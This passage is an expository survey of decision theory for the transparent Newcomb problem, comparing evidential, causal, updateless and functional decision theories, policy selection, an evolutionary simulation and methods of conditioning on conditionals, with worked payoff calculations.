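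However, the ability to commit does not lead every agent to one-box. Meacham considers an agent whose initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes. This agent was never ignorant of the contents and expecting one-boxing to make it rich. It takes both boxes even if it can bind itself, and this choice does not conflict with any preference it held earlier.

### Paying not to look

Under the full-box rule, an agent that cannot bind itself gains nothing by avoiding seeing what is in box B. An agent that knows it follows EDT knows that it would take both boxes on seeing B full, so B is probably empty whether or not the agent looks.

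An EDT agent would pay to avoid the information only in a different variant, which Wells calls Viewcomb. Box B is opaque, and the agent may look inside for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor forecasts only whether the agent will in fact take one box or two, as under the unconditional rule. The agent expects to take both boxes if it looks, whatever it finds, and to take one if it doesn't. With a predictor that is 90 per cent reliable, looking is worth $101,000 and not looking is worth $900,000, so the agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look. At 99 per cent, the figure is $979,000. This is $10 less than the price of the commitment, because a committed agent can still take the $1,000 if it sees that box B is empty.

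EDT thus conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that it is always rational to gather evidence before a decision if doing so costs almost nothing. A CDT agent in Viewcomb looks, takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000. The EDT agent ends up much richer, even after paying a small fee not to look, and someone who looked for free and still took one box would be richer than either. Wells doesn't regard these differences in winnings as evidence about who is rational, since the predictor gives some agents better opportunities than others.

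Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a similar case in which the agent can pay $1 to stay ignorant. They reject EDT for other reasons but are fairly lenient about this payment, because the agent is stopping its later self from making a choice it now regards as bad and would prefer to commit that later self directly if it could. They think EDT does worse in a case where a prisoner pays to rig a light that signals whether he will be tortured. No later decision depends on the light, so the payment only improves his chance of avoiding bad news.

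Wells wanted a case in which EDT agents pay to avoid information and their losses can't be blamed on the predictor. In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and the agent must take the box, either free or for a pointless payment of $3,000. A light gives partial information about both the contents and a prediction of whether the agent will pay. Once the agent has seen the light, whether it is on or off, EDT recommends paying the $3,000, because paying is then evidence that the box holds the cheque. Before seeing the light, the EDT agent prefers to take the box free, so it pays $2,000 not to look and loses an average of $1,000 a game. A CDT agent looks, takes the box free and gains an average of $1,000.

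Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which this happens. He argues that the example could describe four different problems, and that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. As Weatherson explains it, the two agents have different evidence from the outset, because each knows which theory it will follow after seeing the light. Weatherson answers that the same is true in the original Newcomb problem, where evidentialists and causalists can each predict their own choice and so expect different amounts in the opaque box. If that difference makes the comparison unfair to EDT in Wells's case, it also makes the original comparison unfair to CDT.

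## Why does choosing a policy in advance lead to one-boxing?

Before it looks into box B, an EDT agent would pay to bind itself to taking only that box, and leaving the $1,000, if box B is full. An agent that chooses a whole policy using its prior probabilities gets the same benefit without paying.

### The value of a policy

In the evidential form of policy selection, the value of a policy π is

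V(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o, π(o)),

where the sum runs over the observations o that the agent might make. Here there are two, a full box B and an empty one. P(o | π) is the prior probability of observing o given that the agent follows π, and U(o, π(o)) is the payoff from doing what π prescribes on seeing o.

An EDT agent that has already looked compares payoffs for only one observation, and taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more. In the policy formula, changing π can also change the probability of each observation. Suppose the predictor follows the full-box rule and errs 1 per cent of the time. Box B is then full with probability 99 per cent if π takes one box on seeing it full, and 1 per cent if π takes both. Policy 2/1 is therefore worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The table gives the values of all four policies under both rules.

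| Policy | Full-box rule: chance that B is full | Value | Empty-box rule: chance that B is full | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 99% | $990,000 | 99% | $990,000 |
| 1/2 | 1% | $10,010 | 99% | $990,990 |
| 2/1 | 99% | $990,010 | 1% | $10,990 |
| 2/2 | 1% | $11,000 | 1% | $11,000 |

Under the full-box rule, an agent that switches from 2/2 to 2/1 gives up the $1,000 in the 99 per cent of games where it now finds B full, an average loss of $990. But its chance of getting the million rises from 1 to 99 per cent, which is worth $980,000. The difference is the $979,010 that the EDT agent would pay for a commitment.

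The formula also works when the predictor never errs. A ruled-out observation then has probability zero given the policy, so its payoff is multiplied by zero and drops out of the sum. The agent never has to consider what the world would be like given both the policy and an observation that the policy rules out. But it must give each policy a nonzero prior probability, because P(o | π) is conditional on π. An agent that was already certain it would follow 2/2 could not evaluate the alternatives. Soares and Fallenstein raised the same difficulty about single acts.

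### How noise breaks the tie

With a perfect predictor and the full-box rule, 1/1 and 2/1 have the same value. If the predictor errs with probability ε, 2/1 is worth $1,000 × ε more, because its followers take the $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves B empty. This advantage is $10 at an error rate of 1 per cent and a tenth of a cent at one in a million. So if the predictor has any chance of error, policy selection recommends taking both boxes when B is empty.

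*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) points out that a one-boxer does slightly better when box B is transparent. With an opaque box, a one-boxer whom the predictor has misjudged takes an empty box and gets nothing, so one-boxing is worth $990,000. With a transparent box, the agent can see the mistake and take the $1,000, which adds the same $10 to the expected payoff. An agent that follows 2/1 therefore benefits from looking, whereas the EDT agent in Viewcomb would pay not to look.

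The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Policy 2/1 is worth $1,000,000 − $999,000 × ε and policy 2/2 is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × ε, so 2/1 is better whenever ε is below 999/1999, or about 49.975 per cent. A predictor that is right 50.03 per cent of the time is good enough. This is because the million is so much larger than the $1,000. If box B holds H when full and box A holds L, the predictor's accuracy must exceed

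H / (2H − L).

When L is half of H, the predictor must be right more than two-thirds of the time, and as L approaches H, the required accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

### Leaving $1,000 beside an empty box

Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is 1/2, which is worth $990,990 with the noisy predictor. An agent with this policy never leaves the $1,000 if the predictor is perfect. With the noisy predictor, the agent finds B empty in 1 per cent of games, and then it takes only the empty box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

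Many people will find one-boxing in front of an empty box harder to accept than one-boxing in front of a full one. An agent that leaves the $1,000 beside a full box still gets $1 million, while an agent facing an empty box knows that the predictor has misjudged it and that leaving the $1,000 will bring it no money. But the formula treats the two cases alike, because it averages over everything the agent might see. Leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box costs $10 on average, and an agent that planned to take it would have policy 2/2 and expect only $11,000.

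Policy selection therefore recommends taking one box only in the situation the predictor asks about, and both boxes in the other, where the agent's choice doesn't affect the contents of B. That means taking one box when B is full under the full-box rule, but taking one when B is empty and both when B is full under the empty-box rule. This holds as long as the predictor is slightly better than chance, since under the empty-box rule, taking one box only when B is empty beats always taking both whenever the error rate ε is below 1000/2001.

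### Why choosing a policy is not enough

Unlike ordinary EDT, the procedure described so far has the agent choose a policy rather than an act and use its prior rather than the probabilities it has after looking. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that choosing a policy makes no difference here unless the agent also uses its prior.

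A causal graph represents events as points and causal influences as arrows between them. A mechanised causal graph adds a point for each event, representing whatever determines how that event responds to its causes. For the agent's act, this point represents the agent's decision rule, which amounts to its policy when there is only one decision. In the transparent problem, an arrow runs from the policy to the act, and a path runs from the policy through the predictor's method to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing. The prediction and the act together determine the payoff.

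Once the agent has seen B full, its act is no longer evidence about the money, so EDT recommends both boxes.

Suppose the agent chooses a policy but still treats the full box as given. The probability of a full box is then 1 under every policy. Policies 1/2 and 2/2 are each worth $1,001,000, and 1/1 and 2/1 are each worth $1,000,000, so the agent takes both boxes, as it would if it compared single acts. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard even to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a policy after updating gives a different result from choosing an act after updating, so they prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

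The comparison covers six decision theories. In three, the agent updates on what it has seen, and in the other three it chooses a policy without updating. Within each group, one theory evaluates a choice by conditioning on it, another by what it would cause, and the third, a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), by what follows from the output of the agent's decision procedure. The comparison includes the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents running identical source code separately decide whether to cooperate. Each does better if both cooperate than if both defect, but would do better still by defecting against a cooperator.

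| Theory, as MacDermott and colleagues classify it | Original problem | Transparent problem, B full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

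In the transparent problem, a decision theory's recommendation depends only on whether it updates on what the agent sees, not on whether it is evidential or causal. The latter distinction decides the original problem for agents that choose single acts. Even a causal theory recommends taking one box in the transparent problem if it evaluates policies with the prior, because the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's policy.

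### Acting as if one had made a commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to commitment to explain why an agent that has already seen the million should evaluate its options as though it hadn't. EDT and CDT agents would both bind themselves to one-boxing if they had enough warning. If it is rational to commit to something in advance, they argue, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had done so. Making a real commitment takes foresight and may cost money, but an agent can act as it would have committed to act without either.

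Barnett argues in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that it is false, as a general principle, that an agent should do her part in whatever plan would have been best in advance. In an example suggested by Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who preregistered last year gets a $100 discount, but the agent can't remember whether she did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If the probability that she preregistered is p, the expected gain from joining now is $100 × p − $50. She should therefore join only if p is at least one half, even though joining was part of the best plan.

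The example doesn't undermine one-boxing, however. The gym gives the discount to people who filled in a form, whatever they were disposed to do in January. The predictor in the transparent problem instead fills box B for agents that would leave the $1,000, even if they never made a commitment. Barnett treats the earlier registration in the gym case as outside the policy the agent is now choosing, so the agent's uncertainty about it still counts.

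### Functional decision theory

In FDT, an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. They say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the second calculator, because its forecast depends on the function the agent computes.

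An FDT agent that sees box B full therefore considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned "take both" when given a full box as input. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left B empty, so the expected payoff is $11,000. If the procedure returned "take one", the predictor would probably have filled B, and the expected payoff is $990,010, so the agent takes one box.

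While looking at a million dollars, the agent evaluates an option by imagining that the money is probably not there. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent uses these imagined situations to compare options and does not believe them. The agent remains sure that the box in front of it is full.

Their published version of FDT chooses an output only for the input that the agent has actually received. They say they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but that the two agree on every problem in their paper. The two versions also agree under the empty-box rule, where both choose policy 1/2. An agent using the published version takes both boxes when it sees B full, because the prediction doesn't depend on what it does with a full box. When it sees B empty, the prediction does depend on its answer, so it takes one.

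### How the evidential and functional routes differ

Updateless EDT also recommends one-boxing, but without any theory of what depends on what. It requires only the probability of a full box given each policy. Its drawback is that it counts every correlation between a policy and good or bad outcomes, including those unrelated to prediction.

The standard example is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without it get the cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. They recommend smoking, because the lesion isn't based on a prediction of anyone's decisions and so doesn't depend on the output of the agent's procedure. Barnett argues that evidential policy selection leads an agent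 to abstain, because a policy of smoking is correlated with having the lesion, and he considers this a reason to reject evidential policy selection.

MacDermott and colleagues are less worried. As far as they can tell, updateless EDT differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect of being poorly defined, including the smoking lesion. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It also has a practical advantage, because an agent could in principle estimate the probabilities it needs by observing how agents with different policies fare, while nobody can yet say how an agent using FDT would discover what depends on the output of its decision procedure.

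Another difficulty for FDT is that if a procedure in fact returns "take one" for a given input, it is logically impossible for it to return "take both" for that input. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Barnett infers that an FDT agent could "prove" that a bad option would have an arbitrarily good result. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, but they consider the problem technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

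### A causal theory of policies

Barnett tries to keep the benefits of FDT without reasoning about logical impossibilities. In policy-based causal decision theory, the agent considers what would happen if it were the kind of agent that takes a certain act in the problem it faces. The value of act *a* in decision problem D is

V(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = π<sub>D,a</sub>)) · U(o),

where o now stands for an outcome and π<sub>D,a</sub> is the policy of taking *a* in D. The expression "do" means that the agent imagines setting its policy from outside and traces only the effects, without drawing any conclusions about what caused it to have that policy. The policy is a physical thing, such as a program's original source code or an arrangement of neurons. If the predictor studied it, a different policy would have caused a different prediction. In the smoking case, a different policy would not have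 removed the lesion, so this theory recommends smoking.

This makes the result depend on when the policy first existed. Barnett identifies the policy with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, and excludes earlier events that merely led to that system. Otherwise, in a deterministic universe, an agent might have to count the initial state of the universe as its policy. Meacham's predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. If nothing implements the agent's procedure at that time, the policy can't have caused the forecast, so Barnett's theory would recommend taking both boxes. Updateless EDT would still recommend taking only B when it is full, since the agent's policy would be strong evidence of what the predictor did. FDT would too if the predictor made its forecast by working out what the agent's procedure would return.

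Barnett's theory also requires the agent to disregard what she has seen. In one of Barnett's examples, a psychologist tosses a fair coin. On tails, he asks the agent for $5. On heads, he pays her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails. If she chooses a policy while taking tails as given, paying simply loses $5. If she ignores the result and treats the coin as random, as Barnett recommends, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,997.50 and refusing has an expected value of zero.

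In this example, the agent's policy doesn't affect the probability of what she sees, since the coin lands tails half the time whatever she would do. But the payoff after heads depends on what her policy prescribes after tails. To cover such cases, the formula for V(π) needs U(o, π) in place of U(o, π(o)), so that the payoff can depend on the whole policy. The case for ignoring the observation also seems weaker here. An agent that leaves $1,000 beside a full box can say that agents who would take it rarely see a full box, but the agent who pays $5 has no similar argument, because agents who would refuse to pay see tails just as often.

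Barnett admits having no compelling argument for paying in the coin case, and defends the theory mainly with Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent that will ignore the fact that it has reached the city can honestly promise to pay, so the driver rescues it. This defence applies directly to the transparent problem under the full-box rule, because that problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker case.

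### An evolutionary simulation

Topper wanted to settle the transparent problem by experiment rather than philosophical argument, and simulated a population of agents that reproduce according to how much they earn. The simulation begins with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT. In each generation, every agent plays the transparent problem 100 times under the full-box rule. Box A holds 1,000 units, box B holds 10,000 when full, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The program then copies 1 per cent of the agents, with high earners more likely to be chosen, and removes 1 per cent, with low earners more likely to be chosen. It also gives a random type to 0.1 per cent of the agents, so a type can appear even if no agent had it before.

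With these payoffs, an FDT agent earns an average of 9,910 units a game and a CDT agent earns 1,100. According to Topper, FDT spread so quickly that starting with only CDT agents made no difference to the population 200 generations later.

Topper then ran the simulation six more times for 500 generations each, with random payoffs of up to 1,000,000 and a predictor whose accuracy was between 50 and 100 per cent. FDT quickly took over in three of the six runs, the lowest accuracy among them being 68.9 per cent. The other runs don't show that CDT can win, because when the predictor is too inaccurate for the amounts at stake, an FDT agent also takes both boxes, so the two types earn the same and selection favours neither. If the program draws the two payoffs independently, with H the larger and L the smaller, the accuracy exceeds H / (2H − L), the level above which FDT one-boxes, about 61 per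 cent of the time, so three runs in six is unsurprising.

The simulation's design largely guarantees these results. Each agent has a fixed type, and the CDT agents always take both boxes and can't commit or switch to one-boxing. An agent's reproductive success depends on its average earnings over all its games, which depend partly on how often it finds B full. That average estimates V(π), so the simulation selects for the policy with the highest value under the prior. Causal decision theorists already accept that one-boxers earn more on average. They deny that this makes one-boxing rational for an agent that can see what is in the box, and the simulation has no bearing on that question.

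The simulation also does not distinguish FDT from updateless EDT. Topper left out EDT agents because of the theory's problems and unpopularity, but in this game they would have taken both boxes and earned the same as the CDT agents. Updateless EDT agents would have earned the same as the FDT agents. In effect, the simulation compares policy 2/2 with policy 2/1. Agents with policy 1/1 would have averaged 9,900 units, only 10 fewer than the winners, so selection would barely have separated the two groups.

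The outcome also depends on the predictor's rule. Under the empty-box rule with the same payoffs, agents with policy 1/2 would earn the most, an average of 10,890 units, and would come to make up most of the population. These agents take both boxes when B is full, but give up the 1,000 units in box A when the predictor mistakenly leaves B empty.

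## Can an updateless agent evaluate one action without choosing a whole policy?

Choosing a whole policy can take a lot of computation, since an agent with two acts and 20 possible observations has 1,048,576 policies to compare. A simpler method is to look in the box, keep using the prior, and compare only the two acts now available. Wei Dai's original updateless theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, worked this way.

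Garrabrant (2017), in *Conditioning on Conditionals*, asked what an updateless agent should condition on when it evaluates a single action. It can't condition on both the observation *o* and the action *a*, as ordinary EDT does, because it declines to update on *o*. Conditioning on *a* alone won't work either, since an agent that takes both boxes may have done so because box B was empty. The agent instead wants to condition on "I do *a* if I see *o*".

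This conditional is not an ordinary event. An event is a set of possible worlds, and the agent's prior describes each world only by what the agent sees, does and gets. The description of a world where box B is empty doesn't include what the agent would have done if B had been full.

### Staying close to the prior

Garrabrant's approach is to look for a new probability distribution Q that makes a certain given o, but otherwise stays as close as possible to the prior P. He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

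D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / Q(w)),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds w. Suppose that events really follow P, but someone forecasts them using Q. The divergence measures how much worse their forecasts are, on average, than those of someone who uses P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. It also has a direction, because D(Q‖P) usually differs from D(P‖Q).

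Garrabrant considers three definitions of Q:

- Minimize D(Q‖P), requiring that a has probability 1 given o.
- Minimize D(P‖Q), requiring that a has probability x given o, and let x approach 1.
- Minimize D(P‖Q), requiring that the combination "o and some other act" has probability x, and let x approach 0.

The last two need a limit because D(P‖Q) becomes infinite once Q rules out the other acts completely.

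Garrabrant tries the definitions on an example in which the observation and the action are independent and each has two equally likely values, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Conditioning on "I do a<sub>1</sub> if I see o<sub>1</sub>" excludes the combination of o<sub>1</sub> with a<sub>2</sub>. Minimizing D(Q‖P) divides the excluded 1/4 equally among the other three combinations, and so does letting the excluded combination's probability approach 0. Both reduce the probability of o<sub>1</sub> from 1/2 to 1/3. If the probability of a<sub>1</sub> given o<sub>1</sub> approaches 1 instead, the whole 1/4 moves to the combination of o<sub>1</sub> with a<sub>1</sub>, and o<sub>1</sub> keeps its probability of 1/2. Garrabrant prefers this last definition because the agent's choice shouldn't change the probability of an observation that is independent of it.

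D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) both split into two parts, one for the change in how likely o is and one for the change in what the agent does on seeing o, but the direction of the divergence determines how the second part is weighted. In D(Q‖P), the weight is the new probability of o, so making o less likely can reduce the total. In D(P‖Q), the weight is the old probability of o, which is fixed, so the best Q leaves the probability of o unchanged.

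The two definitions that Garrabrant rejects amount to conditioning on the material conditional, which is true in every world except those where the agent sees o and does something other than a. This conditional is an ordinary event, unlike "I do a if I see o", and it is true whenever o doesn't happen.

### The three methods in front of a full box

Garrabrant's post gives no figures for the transparent problem, so the following calculation applies his definitions to the full-box rule with a predictor that errs 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability 1/2 each to policies 2/1 and 2/2, so it is sure it would take both boxes if B were empty. The prior probabilities are then 49.5 per cent for "B full, one box", 0.5 per cent for "B full, both boxes" and 50 per cent for "B empty, both boxes".

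Garrabrant's preferred definition keeps the probability of a full box at 1/2 whichever act the agent considers. One-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $500,500. Two-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000, so the agent takes both boxes, even though it has not updated on seeing that B is full.

Conditioning on the material conditional "if B is full, the agent takes one box" removes only the 0.5 per cent of probability where B is full and the agent takes both. A full box then has probability 0.495 / 0.995, or about 49.7 per cent, and one-boxing is worth about $497,990. Conditioning on "if B is full, the agent takes both" removes the 49.5 per cent where B is full and the agent takes one. A full box then has probability 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1 per cent, and two-boxing is worth about $10,901, so the agent takes one box.

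Conditioning on the policy itself gives $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as before. Conditioning on the material conditional instead undervalues one-boxing by nearly half because it keeps every world where B is empty. In 99 per cent of those worlds, B is empty because the agent has policy 2/2 and would have taken both boxes.

The material conditional also works with a perfect predictor, because the agent never has to condition on "B full, both boxes", which then has probability zero. One-boxing is worth $500,500 because its conditional rules out no worlds, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 because its conditional leaves only the worlds where B is empty.

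### Why the material conditional is a poor general answer

The material conditional gives the right answer here, but the same reasoning fails when there is no predictor. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent receives $100, and let o stand for receiving it. The agent then chooses between act a<sub>1</sub>, which does nothing, and act a<sub>2</sub>, which brings another $1. The agent assigns a prior probability of 90 per cent to choosing a<sub>1</sub>. It should choose a<sub>2</sub>, since its choice has no connection with the coin.

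Conditioning on the material conditional for a<sub>1</sub> removes the 5 per cent of worlds with o and a<sub>2</sub>, so the probability of o becomes 0.45 / 0.95 and a<sub>1</sub> is worth about $47.4. Conditioning on the material conditional for a<sub>2</sub> removes the 45 per cent of worlds with o and a<sub>1</sub>, so the probability of o drops to 0.05 / 0.55 and a<sub>2</sub> is worth about $9.2. The agent gives up a free dollar because it treats an unusual response to winning as evidence that it didn't win. Garrabrant's preferred definition keeps the probability of o at 1/2 and gives the correct values, $50 and $50.50.

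*The Happy Dance Problem*, a follow-up to Garrabrant's post, makes the same point with an agent that has an even chance of getting some money and, if it does, can then do an embarrassing dance. The money is worth $1,000, or $900 with the dance. The agent thinks it is 80 per cent likely to dance if it gets the money. Evaluating the actions with the material conditional gives $400 for dancing and about $167 for not dancing, so the agent dances, even though dancing doesn't make it more likely to get the money.

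In this example, the material conditional recommends dancing whenever the agent's prior probability of dancing, given the money, is above about 54 per cent. In the $100 example, it recommends a<sub>1</sub> whenever the prior probability of a<sub>1</sub> is above about 50.4 per cent. When the differences in payoff are small, it recommends whatever the agent already expected to do. It succeeds in the transparent problem for the same reason. With equal weights on 2/1 and 2/2, 99 per cent of the agents that see B full take one box. If the agent gave policy 2/1 a prior probability of only 0.5 per cent, two-boxing would be the usual response to a full box, and the material conditional would recommend it, even though the value of each policy would be the same as before.

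A commenter on the follow-up objected that an updateless agent would presumably never dance, so it shouldn't think that it probably will. The post's author accepted that this was a serious problem with the example, but replied that a more accurate prior need not help. If the agent is almost certain that it dances when it gets the money, it treats not dancing as evidence that there is no money. It therefore dances, which makes its prior accurate. An agent that is almost certain it won't dance also turns out to be right. One could tell the agent to pick the better of these two self-confirming priors, but it would then be evaluating its options by the prior each leads to, which goes beyond conditioning on a given distribution over acts and outcomes.

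### Learning an "if" statement from someone else

Philosophers had already faced the same choice of methods in Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, which involves no decision. A soldier is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory, each with a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. Headquarters then radios that, if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in its Headquarters area. Should this change her probability of being in Red territory?

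Most people say no. But the standard method of minimizing D(Q‖P), where Q is Judy's new distribution, lowers the probability of Red territory from 50 to about 46.7 per cent. Grove and Halpern (2013) point out in *Probability Update* that this method makes Blue territory more likely for any odds other than 1:1. If Judy knew in advance that she would hear a message of this form, she could apparently become more confident of being in friendly territory before hearing it.

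Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, show that minimizing D(P‖Q) instead, the direction Garrabrant prefers, keeps the probability of Red territory at 50 per cent. They also argue that the material conditional gives the wrong result even when an "if" statement leaves no room for doubt. In their example, Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, indoors if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains they can't have their drinks there. Conditioning on the material conditional would make Sarah think rain less likely, which seems absurdly optimistic.

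In *Learning From Conditionals* (2019), Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad defend the material conditional. They say Sarah learns more than the bare statement, because she can infer that something will stop them from sitting inside. If she also conditions on that obstacle, and it is independent of the weather, her probability of rain doesn't change. They consider the method sound as long as the description includes everything Sarah has learned.

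They do endorse minimizing D(P‖Q) when the statement leaves some doubt, as Judy's message does. The resulting probability therefore jumps when the statement becomes certain. If Headquarters said that Judy was 99.9999 per cent likely to be in the Headquarters area, given that she was in Red territory, her probability of Red would stay at 1/2. If it said 100 per cent, her probability would fall to 1/3, because the message would rule out one of the four quarters. Garrabrant's preferred definition takes the limit of the uncertain cases, so it gives 1/2 even at 100 per cent.

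Learning other "if" statements should change the probability of their first part. In another of Douven and Romeijn's examples, Kate thinks that Henry may have robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him, and she becomes more confident that Henry wasn't the robber. Douven and Romeijn suggest that choosing the right way to update may be a matter of judgement that no further rule can settle.

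The policy in the transparent problem is like the wedding party. The policy explains why "I take one box if I see B full" is true, and the agent has this policy even if it never sees a full box. How the box came to be filled determines whether conditioning on the policy should change the probability of a full box.

### What the probabilities of observations and acts leave out

*The Happy Dance Problem* goes further and concludes from the comparison that no method using only the prior probabilities of observations and acts can handle both dancing and the transparent problem, because those probabilities don't show whether anyone predicted the agent.

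Suppose we change the calculation above so that a fair coin, instead of a predictor, decides whether to fill box B. The agent is 99 per cent sure that it has policy 2/1 and gives the other 1 per cent to 2/2. The prior probabilities are the same as before: 49.5 per cent for "B full, one box", 0.5 per cent for "B full, both boxes" and 50 per cent for "B empty, both boxes". But now the agent should take both boxes, because the coin doesn't depend on its policy.

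| Method | Predictor fills B: one box | Both boxes | Coin fills B: one box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's preferred definition | $500,500 | $501,000 | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| Material conditional | $497,990 | $10,901 | $497,990 | $10,901 |
| Conditioning on the policy | $990,010 | $11,000 | $500,500 | $501,000 |

Garrabrant's preferred definition gets the coin case right and the predictor case wrong, and the material conditional does the reverse. Any other formula that used only these probabilities and payoffs would also recommend the same act in both cases. Conditioning on the policy succeeds because the prior then also includes the correlation between the agent's policy and the contents of the box.

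The follow-up post adds this fact with "observation counterfactuals", which are statements about what the agent's code does on different inputs. "If I saw the money, I would dance" can then be true or false even in a world where the agent gets no money. When the money is independent of the agent's code, conditioning on such a statement removes equal proportions of the worlds with money and the worlds without it. When a predictor has examined the code, the proportions differ, and the agent can take the difference into account.

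In a comment on *The Happy Dance Problem*, Dai asked why the post needed a new notation. He would have written S("M") = "H", the mathematical statement that the agent's source code S returns "dance" when its input is "money". Dai had conjectured that an agent could condition on this like any other uncertain mathematical statement, once there was a satisfactory theory for assigning them probabilities. The statement would be correlated with the money because part of the predictor analyses S, and the result of that analysis should depend on what S returns. Dai asked whether logical induction, a more recent method for assigning these probabilities, produces this correlation, but left the question open.

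Grove and Halpern solve Judy's problem similarly. They enlarge the set of possibilities to include what Headquarters might believe about her location, so that the message from Headquarters becomes an ordinary event. With some plausible assumptions about what Headquarters might have said, Judy can condition on the message and still give Red territory a probability of 1/2. *Updating Probabilities* calls the original set the "naive space" and the enlarged set the "sophisticated space". In the table, the material conditional is conditioning in the naive space, and conditioning on the policy is conditioning in a sophisticated space.

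Enlarging the space requires specifying how the new facts are correlated with the old ones. Grove and Halpern warn that several enlarged spaces may seem equally natural and give different answers. *The Happy Dance Problem* calls it cheating to add a policy variable and simply fill in the probabilities given each policy, because doing so requires already knowing how to condition on a policy. This objection seems too harsh for the standard transparent problem, which specifies how often the predictor fills the box for each kind of agent. It applies more strongly to an agent that has to work out for itself who is predicting it and how well.

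### Conditioning the agent and its prediction together

Garrabrant saw that his preferred definition would fail in the transparent problem, because an agent using it believes it can never change the probability of what it observes. He suggested a repair for the case where the predictor runs a copy of the agent. The agent could condition on "I do a if I see o" for both itself and the copy at once. Neither can affect its own observation, but the copy can affect what the real agent sees.

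Under the full-box rule, the predictor always shows its copy of the agent a full box, so "I take one box if I see B full" is an ordinary event for the copy. Suppose the copy always answers as the real agent would, and the 1 per cent error comes from the predictor sometimes misreading the answer. Conditioning on the copy's taking one box raises the probability that the real box is full to 99 per cent. Applying "I take one box if I see B full" to the real agent does not change that probability, so one-boxing is worth $990,010. The same steps value two-boxing at $11,000, so the repaired definition agrees with policy selection.

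Garrabrant gives no formula for conditioning both instances at once, and further calculation shows that the order matters. If the agent applies the conditional to the real instance first and then to the copy, one-boxing is worth about $990,109, close to the earlier figure, but two-boxing is worth about $503,513. The first step holds the probability of a full box at 1/2 while requiring the real agent to take both boxes. In the agent's prior, an agent that takes both boxes sees a full one only if the predictor has erred, so this step makes predictor errors very common, and the second step doesn't undo this. The agent still takes one box, but it greatly overvalues two-boxing.

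Garrabrant found the repair unsatisfying because the agent has to know in advance where all its copies are. If it overlooks the copy in the predictor and conditions only the real instance, it calculates $500,500 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, so it takes both. Knowing which parts of the world are instances of itself is different from knowing whether it is the predicted instance.

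A commenter on *The Happy Dance Problem* described a causal version of the same idea. The agent has a causal model in which some points are labelled as under its control, and it looks for the best rule for setting them. If no point inside the predictor is labelled, the agent will probably take both boxes even in the original Newcomb problem. If the predictor fully simulates the agent and the model labels the simulation too, the agent takes one box even when it can see the money. The commenter called the labelling "magical". The post's author agreed that such an agent must somehow identify what it controls, and regarded observation counterfactuals as a less magical way to do this.

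It is also unclear what counts as a copy. A predictor might forecast the agent's choice from a brain scan, a proof about its source code or statistics about similar people, without running anything that sees a full box and decides. Conditioning on the policy still works in these cases because it requires only a correlation between the policy and the prediction.

### Choosing one part of a policy

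An agent can condition on a fact about its policy without choosing the rest of it. Instead of conditioning on policy 2/1, it can condition on "my policy takes one box when B is full", which is true of both 1/1 and 2/1. The value of act a after observation o is then

V(a at o) = Σ P(π | π(o) = a) · V(π),

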